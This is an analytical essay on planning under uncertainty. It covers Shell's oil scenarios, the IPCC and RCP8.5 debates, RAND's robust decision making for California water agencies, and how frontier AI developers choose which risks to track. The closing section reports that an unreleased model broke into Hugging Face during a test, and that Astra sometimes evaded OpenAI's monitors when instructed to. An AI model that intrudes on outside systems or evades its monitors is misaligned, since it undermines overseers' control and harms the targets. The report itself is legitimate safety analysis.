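Shell's first scenarios, described in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), were four from 1971: business as usual, a tripling of the taxes that oil-producing countries charged, low economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Each was internally consistent, but Shell's top managers could not see what to do with them. Wack concluded that putting different numbers on obvious uncertainties helped nobody. His team began to separate what was uncertain from what was "predetermined", meaning events that had already happened but whose effects had yet to arrive. His example was heavy rain on the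 upper Ganges, after which people downstream can expect a flood within days.

To find out what was predetermined in the oil market, the team asked how much oil each exporting country had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than it could spend. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to fall. No country had both large reserves and enough use for the income, so none had a good reason to pump as much as importers would want. Oil companies' plans implied that Saudi Arabia would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which the team decided no Saudi government could justify at home.

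In September 1972 the planners presented six new scenarios in two families. The A family had an oil supply disruption in about 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The B family assumed there would be enough oil, mainly to show managers how much they would have to believe for that to be true. One B scenario needed three "miracles": huge discoveries in every oil region, producers happy to run down their reserves, and no war or accident while there was no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of sufficient discoveries at 30% for each region. If there were three regions and their chances were independent, the chance of success in all three would be 2.7%.

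Wack used judgments of likelihood. He described the A family as the most likely outcome, and by 1973 he considered the disruption certain, with only its date and size in doubt. Shell attached no probabilities to its scenarios, but managers knew which ones the planners believed.

### Changing what managers assumed

Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they were often right. They worked while the world stayed the same, but failed at turning points, when a company most needed them. He thought better forecasting would not fix this, because the business world had become too unstable for anyone to derive a single right forecast from the past. He wanted managers to accept the uncertainty and to question the picture of the world behind their decisions. At Shell that picture was of steady growth, in which the company would find oil, build refineries and order tankers. In a second article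 that year, which Fosbrook (2017) quotes in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, Wack wrote that scenarios "aim at perceptions inside the heads of decision-makers".

The 1973 scenarios therefore treated disruption as the normal expectation. Wack compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. For managers who still wanted to expand, his team added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. A new oil facility usually took 5 years to bring into service and 15 years to pay off. Managers could use the phantoms to work out how much they would regret preparing for a shock that came late. They could calculate that loss without a probability, but to decide whether to risk it they needed at least a rough idea of how likely the delay was, which Wack supplied by calling the phantoms illusions.

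Wilkinson and Kupers report that by the mid-1970s Shell usually produced three scenarios, and that managers were tempted to pick the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 the company normally produced two.

### Did the scenarios change decisions before the oil shock?

In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and prices soon quadrupled. Shell (2013), in an anniversary booklet, credits its scenarios with leaving its decision-makers "mentally prepared for the worst". There is weaker evidence that they acted on the scenarios beforehand.

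Wack estimated that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He considered the 1973 set far more successful, but admitted that the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts. Wilkinson and Kupers write that Shell issued six scenarios in January 1973 and two more, focused on an energy shortage, nine months later, around the time of the embargo. Since a new facility took about five years to complete, the last scenarios came too late to change what Shell owned when prices rose. They could still have helped managers understand the shock and respond quickly, which is much of what Wack claimed for them.

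The planners were also more accurate about the direction of prices than about how much they would change. Jefferson notes that the highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. He had privately guessed $10 to $12 and says the actual rise was in line with that.

One decision that he does trace to the scenarios turned out badly. Planners had argued that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought out Shell's share in 1981. Some people had recognised as early as 1971 that long construction times were a problem. Shell had a plausible account of growing demand for nuclear power, but it also needed an estimate of whether this reactor would make money.

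Historians disagree about how the scenarios affected Shell. Fosbrook questions the link between the scenarios and better strategy or profits, and attributes much of Wack's fame to business journalists and former colleagues. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, accepts much of this criticism but finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence the company. British government records also suggest that the scenarios affected how ministers responded to the energy crisis, because Shell had decided to warn the governments of oil-importing countries.

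Even so, it is hard to credit the method itself. Turnbull notes that other oil companies also warned of shortages, and *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) mentions a BP study that predicted limits on supply as early as 1967. *Ghost in a Shell* also argues that Shell used scenarios to persuade governments and the public that multinational oil companies should keep their central role. This gives outsiders a reason for caution, because a company can choose stories that suit its interests, and readers have less to check them against if it never says how likely they are.

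The scenarios probably helped Shell make sense of the shock faster, but there is little evidence that they put the company in a much better position beforehand. Wilkinson and Kupers report that top management largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s.

### The argument over the IPCC's scenarios

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000, sorted its 40 scenarios into four families. Each had a storyline about population, economic growth and technology, and none included new policies to limit climate change. The report stated that there was "no single most likely" scenario and gave none a probability. Climate scientists ran these emissions through their models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

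In May 2001, the Stanford climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that people deciding how to respond to global warming need to know how likely the different outcomes are (*What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, Schneider 2001). Warming of 5.8°C calls for a different response if it is as likely as 3°C than if it is a remote possibility. He warned that if the experts who wrote the scenarios would not estimate these likelihoods, users would make their own guesses with less knowledge.

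Treating all the scenarios as equally likely is the obvious default, but the resulting probabilities depend on how the scenarios are grouped. The IPCC highlighted six scenarios, three of which came from A1, a family with rapid economic growth. Giving the six scenarios equal weight puts the chance of an A1 future at 50%, while giving the four families equal weight puts it at 25%. In July 2001 two climate researchers published a probability range for future warming in *Science*, treating 35 of the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely because they had no better way to weight them.

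Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC report, replied to Schneider in *Nature* that summer. They argued that scientists can estimate the probability of a physical event from repeated measurements, but can't do the same for future emissions because the twenty-first century happens only once. Those emissions depend on a long series of social and political choices, each of which affects the next. They feared that putting probabilities on these choices would replace real uncertainty with a false impression of expert knowledge.

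Their objection is strongest when the reader is one of the people making the choice. A government deciding whether to cut emissions should not treat its own policy as a matter of chance. If it read that high emissions were only 5% likely because experts expected strict policies, it might relax the policies that the estimate relied on. But a city planning a sea wall has almost no influence over global emissions, so it has to judge how likely other people's choices are.

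Probabilities can also be conditional, which avoids part of the dispute. A scientist can estimate how likely a given amount of warming is *if* emissions follow a certain path, without saying how likely the path is. *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (Schneider and Mastrandrea, 2005) comp ​ares the chances of dangerous warming under different paths. A government needs this comparison when it chooses between policies, but the city still needs to know which path the world is likely to take.

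### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

In 2011 climate researchers adopted four new standard pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre it reaches by 2100. It assumed a large population, slow technical progress, heavy coal use and no climate policy. Researchers meant the four pathways to cover the range in the published literature so that they could explore it with climate models, and they didn't assign probabilities to these pathways either.

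Many researchers, officials and journalists nevertheless came to treat RCP8.5 as the future to expect if the world did nothing more about climate change. That description came partly from its developers, who had called it a relatively conservative "business as usual" case. The other three pathways all had lower emissions, so it was natural to present RCP8.5 as the world without climate policy and a lower pathway as the world with it. Climate modellers also used RCP8.5 often because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation.

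Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this reading in *Nature* in January 2020. They pointed out that reaching RCP8.5 would generally require coal use to grow fivefold by 2100, which exceeded some estimates of recoverable coal. Under the policies of the time, they expected about 3°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They argued that treating the extreme case as the likely one made cutting emissions look harder than it was and could lead to poor planning. They wanted researchers to keep using RCP8.5 but to label it an unlikely worst case and use more plausible scenarios alongside it.

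Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway later that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and argued that the pathway remained useful for studying risks up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on high estimates of emissions from land use, which offset lower emissions from fossil fuels. Even a close match over 15 years is weak evidence that coal use will rise fivefold by 2100.

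A better defence is that planners need extreme cases for stress tests. The designer of a flood barrier may want to know whether it would survive severe warming, however unlikely that is. A given level of emissions could also cause more warming than expected, for instance if thawing soils release more carbon. Schneider, who had asked for probabilities, also saw the value of extreme cases. His essay *The worst-case scenario* explored a world with 1,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, slightly more than RCP8.5 reaches by 2100.

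A stress test can show that a barrier would fail under an extreme pathway, but deciding whether to buy a stronger one also requires a probability for that pathway. Suppose that strengthening the barrier costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage under the extreme pathway, but none otherwise. The break-even probability is 10%. Two cities could read the same study of the pathway, and the one that thinks it is business as usual, with a chance of perhaps 50%, should pay for the work, while the one that thinks its chance is 2% should not.

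The newest set of scenarios drops emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed it for the next round of climate model comparisons and circulated their proposal in 2025. They judged the old top level implausible given cheaper renewable energy, existing climate policies and recent emission trends. RCP8.5 may still have been plausible in 2011, since renewable energy became far cheaper in the years that followed. They kept a high scenario, with lower emissions than before, for studying severe outcomes. The change shows that scenario designers cannot entirely avoid judging likelihood, because they have to decide where the range should stop.

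### Why more detail can narrow the range

Granger Morgan and David Keith made a broader criticism in *Climatic Change* in 2008. They argued that presenting several detailed stories is more likely to narrow the range of futures people consider than to widen it as advocates of scenarios hope. Added detail makes a story feel more probable (the conjunction fallacy) and makes other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. Someone who has absorbed a vivid story in which high emissions come from coal and a growing population may overlook a future in which they come from cheap gas and rapid economic growth. The same concern applies to detailed stories about AI, such as *AI 2027*.

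Their case rests mainly on psychological research into judgement, and less on direct comparisons of planners who did and did not use scenarios. The experiment by Derbyshire and colleagues gives it some support, because asking people for "plausible" values barely widened their ranges. Shell's experience counts partly against it, because Wack's stories persuaded some managers to consider a disruption they had ignored. However, he was also trying to make them confident that it would come.

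Morgan and Keith recommended that analysts first ask which quantity matters to the person making the decision, then look for many different ways it could end up high or low, and finally estimate probabilities for broad ranges of it. Asking for the probability of a single scenario makes little sense, because the chance that emissions will follow one exact path for a century is practically zero. A range avoids this problem, since experts can at least try to estimate the chance that emissions in 2100 will be higher than today's.

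### When authors can leave probabilities out

Wack could do without numerical probabilities because he presented his scenarios to Shell's managers in person. He could tell them that the A family was likely and the three miracles were not, and correct them if they misunderstood. Nobody could do this for RCP8.5, which spread through thousands of studies. Its developers described their assumptions in technical papers, but readers of the later studies often saw little more than the pathway's name and results.

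A label such as "unlikely worst case, for stress tests", with the reasons for it, would have been enough for many readers and would have prevented most of the confusion without precise probabilities. Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection to false precision is much weaker against such a label. The label would have needed a date and regular revision, because a pathway that was defensible in 2011 had become much harder to defend by 2025. A city with a break-even probability of 10% would still need to know whether "unlikely" meant 2% or 20%.

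## Robust decision making in California water planning

In the mid-2000s, water agencies in southern California had to plan their supplies decades ahead. Climate projections left open whether the region would become wetter or drier, and there was no agreed probability for either. Researchers at RAND helped one agency use robust decision making, a method that tests plans against many possible futures to find plans that do acceptably in most of them. Analysts first look for the futures in which a plan fails, and ask how likely those futures are only at the end.

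### How the method works

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) is a book-length explanation of the method. An ordinary decision analysis starts with a probability for each uncertain quantity and calculates which plan does best on average. Lempert and colleagues thought this did not work for long-term policy because of deep uncertainty, which they define to include disagreement about what would count as a good result. They therefore start with the plans, which Lempert (2020) calls doing the analysis "backwards".

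The analysts first work with the people affected to list the uncertainties none of them control, the actions available, the goals for judging results, and the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results. For a water agency, the uncertainties include rainfall and population growth, the actions include recycling and conservation, and the goals include low costs and few shortages. The relationships are the equations of a computer model that tracks water flowing into and out of the area.

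A computer then runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertainties. Lempert and colleagues want the futures to be as varied as possible. They would rather include a few impossible futures than miss one that matters, since people can remove the impossible ones later.

To compare plans, they calculate regret, which they take from the statistician L. J. Savage. When the goal is to keep costs down, the formula is:

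regret of a plan in a future = cost of the plan in that future − cost of the cheapest plan in that future

A plan has zero regret in a given future if people would have chosen it knowing that future was coming. A robust plan has low regret across a wide range of futures and under different people's goals. Analysts sometimes divide regret by the best achievable result, because falling $100 short matters more when the best plan earns $200 than when it earns $1 million.

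Next, the analysts look for what the plan's failures have in common, a step called scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines the resulting scenarios as sets of futures in which a proposed policy misses its goals. Statistical software searches the results for a short description of these futures, such as "rainfall drops by more than 10%".

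Coverage and density measure how good a description is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the description, and density is the share of futures fitting the description in which the plan fails. Suppose a plan fails in 100 of 500 futures. If rainfall drops by more than 10% in 160 futures, and the plan fails in 90 of those, the description has 90% coverage but only 56% density. Adding "and imports fall by a quarter" might narrow it to 80 futures with 72 failures, which lowers coverage to 72% and raises density to 90%. The extra condition makes the scenario less probable, as added detail always does, but the planner can see what it adds to the explanation of the failures.

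Finally, the planners revise the plan to address the failures and test it again. Many of the revised plans are adaptive, meaning they specify some actions now and others that depend on what people observe later. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* presents this process as a cycle of proposing a plan, finding the groups of futures where it is vulnerable, and weighing the cost of protecting against them.

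### Three plans and two futures

An invented example shows how revising a plan can reduce the need for a probability. An agency expects either mild or severe climate change. Its light plan is to repair pipes and buy extra water in droughts. Its heavy plan is to build a large recycling plant now. Its staged plan is to buy the land and design the plant now, but build it only if reserves start to fall. Costs are in millions of dollars.

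| Plan | Cost if mild | Cost if severe | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 20 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Heavy | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Staged | 3 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The staged plan isn't the cheapest in either future, but it never costs more than 2 above the cheapest plan. A planner using the minimax regret rule, which selects the plan with the smallest maximum regret, would choose it without using probabilities.

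The planner can then check how far that choice depends on probability. If the chance of the severe future is p, the expected costs are 1 + 19p for the light plan, 3 + 8p for the staged plan and 8 + p for the heavy plan. The light plan is cheapest when p is below about 18%, the heavy plan when p is above about 71%, and the staged plan in between. So the planner needs to know only whether p is between about 18% and 71%, much as a planner considering a single precaution needs to know only whether the probability is above break-even.

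Without the staged plan, the agency would have had to choose between the light and heavy plans, and the heavy plan would have been the better choice only if the chance of the severe future was above about 39%. Two experts who put that chance at 25% and 55% would therefore have recommended different plans. With the staged plan available, both should recommend it without changing their forecasts. An expert who put the chance at 5% should still prefer the light plan, which would cost 1.95 on average, compared with 3.4 for the staged plan.

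### The Inland Empire Utilities Agency

Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, applied this approach to water management in California. They ran computer models many times, used statistics to pick out the cases that mattered most to decision-makers' choices, and turned those cases into narrative scenarios. Shell's planners had instead written their scenarios first and then tested strategies against them.

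RAND then worked with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, east of Los Angeles. According to Lempert, the agency served 800,000 people and might have had to serve another 300,000 by 2025. Just over half of its water came from a local groundwater basin and about a third from imports. Under its 2005 plan, it would use 75% more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled water by 2025. The agency was confident the plan would work if the climate stayed as it had been, but had not tested it against a different climate.

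RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes the test. Climate scientists combined projections from 21 global models. By 2030, average summer temperatures would almost certainly rise, by 0.1 to 2°C. Winter rain and snow might increase by about 10% but were more likely to decrease, by up to 20%. The scientists turned these projections into hundreds of possible monthly weather records for the area. RAND fed these records into a model of the agency's water system, along with different assumptions about urban growth, groundwater, imports, costs, and how quickly the agency would complete its projects.

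The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so the researchers concentrated on 200 futures with less rain and snow. They counted the plan as failing if the cost of supplying water until 2040 plus the cost of any shortages exceeded $3.75 billion, 20% more than the agency would expect to pay if all its own assumptions held. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

The plan stayed within the limit in about 80 of these drier futures, so drier weather alone did not explain the failures. Scenario discovery showed that high costs were likely only when three things happened together: a large drop in rain and snow, a large effect of climate change on imported water, and less water soaking naturally into the groundwater basin. This gave the agency something more specific than "climate change" to plan for, and managers could watch for it.

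RAND compared nine plans. Five were fixed, consisting of the original plan and four versions with extra measures from the start, such as greater efficiency or capturing more storm water to refill the basin. Under the other four, which were adaptive, the agency would monitor the gap between available supply and demand. If the five-year average of that gap fell below a set level, the agency would add efficiency measures and capture more storm water.

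Adding only this rule to the original plan reduced the number of failures from about 120 to 30. Taking every extra measure from the start eliminated almost all failures. The agency could therefore get much of this protection without committing to every measure upfront, if its managers acted when reserves fell.

The agency estimated that most local measures would cost less than importing water, so doing more now would save money and also reduce the risk. The main reasons to wait, such as staff time and the political effort of persuading the community, were harder to measure. If imports had been cheaper, the agency would have had to pay for protection, and the probability of a dry future would have mattered more.

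By 2008 the agency was using the results to explain its existing plan to partner agencies and the public, and to argue for the more ambitious measures. *Robust Decision Making*, a briefing note from the climate adaptation research project MEDIATION, describes Lempert and Groves's 2010 study as a comprehensive, formal application of the method. The case is good evidence that the method can find weaknesses in a real plan and suggest useful changes, but weaker evidence that it beats the alternatives, since RAND developed the method and also reported that the agency found it helpful.

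### Probability at the end

Lempert and colleagues showed in 2003 how to bring probability back in at the end of the analysis. To illustrate the method, not to give policy advice, they examined how the world could combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. After rejecting several simpler strategies, they arrived at one they called Safety Valve, which set ten-year targets for pollution relative to economic output but let governments relax them if they became too expensive.

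The researchers tested Safety Valve in 2,278 futures and found high regret in 51, about 2% of them. In those 51, the best alternative on average was a strategy that enforced its targets whatever the cost. They calculated that each of the 51 futures would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others before decision-makers should switch to the stricter strategy. The 51 futures would then have a combined probability of just under a fifth.

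Nobody could say exactly how likely these conditions were, but decision-makers could discuss whether their probability was anywhere near 20%. An ordinary analysis would have required the group to agree on probabilities for dozens of inputs before seeing any results. Here they had to judge only one, and they knew which decision depended on it.

### Do the ranges hide probabilities?

Critics can object that the method relies on unstated probabilities from the start. Analysts choose how far each uncertainty can vary and how to sample within that range, and both choices affect how often a plan fails. Suppose a plan fails whenever rainfall drops by more than 10%. If the analysts sample evenly between no change and a 20% drop, the plan fails in half of the futures. If they extend the range to a 40% drop, it fails in three-quarters of them, although neither the plan nor the climate has changed.

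The 2003 study shows how much such limits can matter. Lempert and colleagues started with 5,000 futures and discarded more than half because the population in 2050 was outside the range they considered plausible. The weather records in the Inland Empire study also depended on assumptions. *Developing and Applying Uncertain Global Climate Change Projections for Regional Water Management* (Groves, Yates and Tebaldi, 2008) describes a way of generating local weather that follows climate projections while preserving many statistical patterns from the past. Such a sample may miss futures in which droughts behave differently than they did in the past.

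A count of failures is not a probability, and the method doesn't require anyone to treat it as one. In the rainfall example, the plan fails if rainfall drops by more than 10%, whichever range is used. The analysts can report that condition and assess its likelihood later. But a reader who sees that a plan failed in 120 of 200 futures will naturally think of a 60% chance of failure, especially when a chart ranks nine plans by their number of failures.

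The comparison between plans can still be reliable. If the adaptive plan's 30 failures all occurred in futures where the original plan also failed, the adaptive plan is no more likely to fail than the original, whatever probabilities are assigned to the futures. If some occurred in other futures, the ranking depends on how likely those futures are. Analysts could address much of this objection by reporting how many futures caused both plans to fail.

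### When one absurd future decides

Minimax regret has a different weakness in that a single extreme future can determine the choice. Suppose the invented example included a third future, a fifty-year drought in which the light plan costs 100, the staged plan 60 and the heavy plan 30. The staged plan's maximum regret would rise from 2 to 30 while the heavy plan's stayed at 7, so the rule would select the heavy plan even if the chance of such a drought were one in a million. If the mild and severe futures are otherwise equally likely, the heavy plan is cheaper on average only when the chance of the drought is above about 5%.

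The choice can also depend on a plan that nobody adopts. Suppose the agency in the original two-future example could also build a huge reservoir, which would cost 15 if the change is mild but only 2 if it is severe, because the agency could sell water to its neighbours. The reservoir's maximum regret is 14, so a planner following the rule rejects it. But including it lowers the best achievable cost in the severe future from 9 to 2, which raises the staged plan's maximum regret to 9, while the heavy plan's remains at 7. The planner therefore switches from the staged plan to the heavy one. British energy planners call the rule "least worst regret", and *Decision making for future energy systems* (2020), a report for the energy regulator Ofgem, discusses concerns about its use.

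Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that minimax regret can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, and that participants can manipulate the result by misstating how much weight they give to different futures. They therefore look for low regret across many futures and let people examine the worst cases before deciding what to do about them.

Safety Valve's worst case shows why this examination is necessary. In that future, leaders in developing countries care nothing about human health and let pollution grow until waves of epidemics devastate the population. The researchers call this scenario "perverse" and suggest that participants might reject it or change how the model represents future leaders, but they warn that perverse scenarios sometimes happen. Removing one means judging it too unlikely to matter, so the group is using probability again before the final step. But everyone can see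 which future the group removed and argue about the reason.

### When no good model exists

The method also needs a model that calculates how each plan would perform in each future. A water agency can build a useful one because water that enters its area has to go somewhere, and engineers can measure most of the flows. Planners for AI emergencies have no comparable model of how governments, companies and AI systems would behave.

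A poor model can also leave out the most useful actions. The Safety Valve study's model could not represent public health programmes or research spending, so the researchers could not test either as a way to prevent the epidemics. The British pandemic assessments similarly left out countermeasures.

Lempert and colleagues reply that their model only has to generate a wide range of plausible results, not predict the future, and that analysts can build it from expert rules or a simple table if they have nothing better. People can also add what the model lacks. A group of RAND experts proposed three surprises for the sustainability study: a sudden technological advance, a global epidemic, and a future generation that lives in a virtual world and doesn't care about anything people value today. The researchers added each one to the model, and Safety Valve still did fairly well. This approach does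 little about surprises that nobody in the room can imagine and describe in equations.

In *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans*, Groves, Bloom and colleagues (2013) demonstrated a simpler version of the Inland Empire analysis for an irrigation district in the Sierra Nevada foothills. There too, the final choice depended partly on the managers' expectations about the conditions in which their plan was vulnerable.

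### Later use in California

The method has spread to larger water suppliers. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* covers the federal Bureau of Reclamation's use of it to study supply and demand on the Colorado River. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a test, completed in early 2020, of Metropolitan's 2015 plan. Metropolitan, the region's main water importer, had begun using methods for deep uncertainty with its 2010 plan, partly to decide when to adapt.

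*Identifying and Planning for Vulnerabilities in the San Bernardino Valley Municipal Water* (Miro 2022) compared supply and demand in the nearby San Bernardino Valley across 1,872 futures. It examined whether new local projects and measures to reduce demand would be enough to close the gaps. It also identified signposts, which are observable changes that would indicate when demand might exceed supply and the water district might need to revise its plans. Managers can watch for these signposts without agreeing on a forecast.

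## How OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind choose which risks to track

AI developers can't simulate what their products will do in the world the way a water agency can simulate how its plans would perform in a thousand futures, so they choose which risks to track with short written tests. They publish these tests in frontier safety frameworks, their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such policies. They share elements such as capability thresholds.

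### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses mainly on "Tracked Categories", the abilities that OpenAI measures before major releases and prepares safeguards for. A risk must meet five criteria to qualify.

| Test | What OpenAI must be able to show | What the answer helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway leads from the ability to severe harm | Whether the scenario is credible |
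| Severe | The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | Whether the scenario is big enough to matter |
| Measurable | Evaluations can closely track the ability | When to act |
| Net new | Nobody could cause this harm with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Whether controlling the model would help |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the harm at once, or could not feasibly repair it | Whether precautions must come first |

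None of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk requires a probability. To call a risk plausible, OpenAI only has to "identify a causal pathway", even if the chance of it happening is one in a million. Britain's 2019 risk assessment, by contrast, set a minimum likelihood for most accidents and natural hazards.

The last three tests in the table are about what the company can usefully do. A threshold is no help if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. If a terrorist could do the same damage with a search engine, withholding the model would prevent very little. If society can repair a harm after it appears, a developer can wait and respond then. The "net new" test also covers old kinds of attack if AI makes them possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for less skilled attackers.

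OpenAI therefore selects risks much as the usefulness-first view recommends. It evaluates "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" later, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough to release a model. The framework sets no numerical limit. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and leaves that judgement to an internal advisory group and, finally, to the company's leadership.

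A risk must also pass every test to be tracked, so exceptional severity cannot make up for failing one.

### One risk that passes and two that do not

Biological weapons meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk. OpenAI's main concern is that a model could help "novices", people with only basic technical training, to make a known biological threat. The process has five stages: having the idea, acquiring materials, producing more of the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it. OpenAI has evaluations for all five, including questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. A successful attack could kill thousands of people, novices could not have carried one out with the tools of 2021, and nobody can call back a pathogen once it starts to spread. OpenAI could conclude that the risk meets its criteria without estimating how many novices would attempt an attack.

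OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological risks in a lower tier, the "Research Categories", which covers abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five tests. It moved them there in 2025, explaining that the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the risks outside a classified setting. The risks therefore fail the test of measurability, however bad a nuclear explosion would be. OpenAI also mentioned physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which make the harm less likely whatever a model can do.

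A Research Category has no threshold that would automatically delay a release. OpenAI promises to develop the category's threat model, work on ways to measure the capability involved and publish summaries where feasible. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about nuclear weapons.

Persuasion is in neither tier. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, tracked it, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had already reached the "medium" level. Ranking risks by how close models were to posing them would have given OpenAI a reason to keep it. OpenAI removed it, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It now deals with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

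Regulation can lead a company to return to a risk it had stopped tracking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, although neither is a Tracked Category.

### How Meta and Google DeepMind differ

OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, with helping to inform its own tests. Meta started with a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as an AI system breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. For each outcome, Meta's staff wrote threat scenarios that could lead to it and worked out which abilities a model would need.

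Meta tracked an outcome only if it was plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. To count an outcome as plausible, its staff had to be able to simulate a scenario leading to it. This worked much like a test for measurability, which Meta did not have as a separate criterion. Its thresholds depended on how much a model would contribute to a scenario. If a model would uniquely enable one and Meta could not mitigate the risk, Meta would stop developing the model. If the model gave significant help but not enough to carry out a scenario, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk.

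A test of how much risk a model adds needs a baseline, and if that baseline moves with each new model, the test can miss a growing risk. Suppose each generation of models makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last. No model looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but after ten generations the chance of success is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. OpenAI guards against this when it selects risks by using the tools of 2021 as its baseline. The protection is weaker when OpenAI sets safeguards, because a separate clause says it may relax them if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, say so publicly, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor.

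Google DeepMind's researchers study the paths by which a model could cause severe harm in a high-risk field, then look for the minimum ability the model would need to play a part. They call this a critical capability level. The company uses it to decide when to act, but if the researchers miss a path that requires less ability, they will set the level too high.

Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and its risk assessments end with an explicit decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In September 2025 it added a critical level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies have similar models and similar concerns about severity, but they reached opposite conclusions about much the same risk.

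Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some fields alongside the critical capability levels. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered this an improvement but found that the company still relied on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind choose which risks to track in broadly similar ways. All three look for the credible pathway to extreme harm described in the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report, then turn it into a level of ability they can watch for, as Anthropic does with its own thresholds. None of them uses a numerical probability to decide whether a risk belongs on the list.

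### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI has two thresholds for each ability it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

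The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical capability level.

OpenAI paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It also extended automatic monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

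OpenAI had already slowed training because of a separate incident, in which another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

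That run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also gone from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system. When tested on a set of 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and exploited two others that nobody had reported.

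OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, described Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

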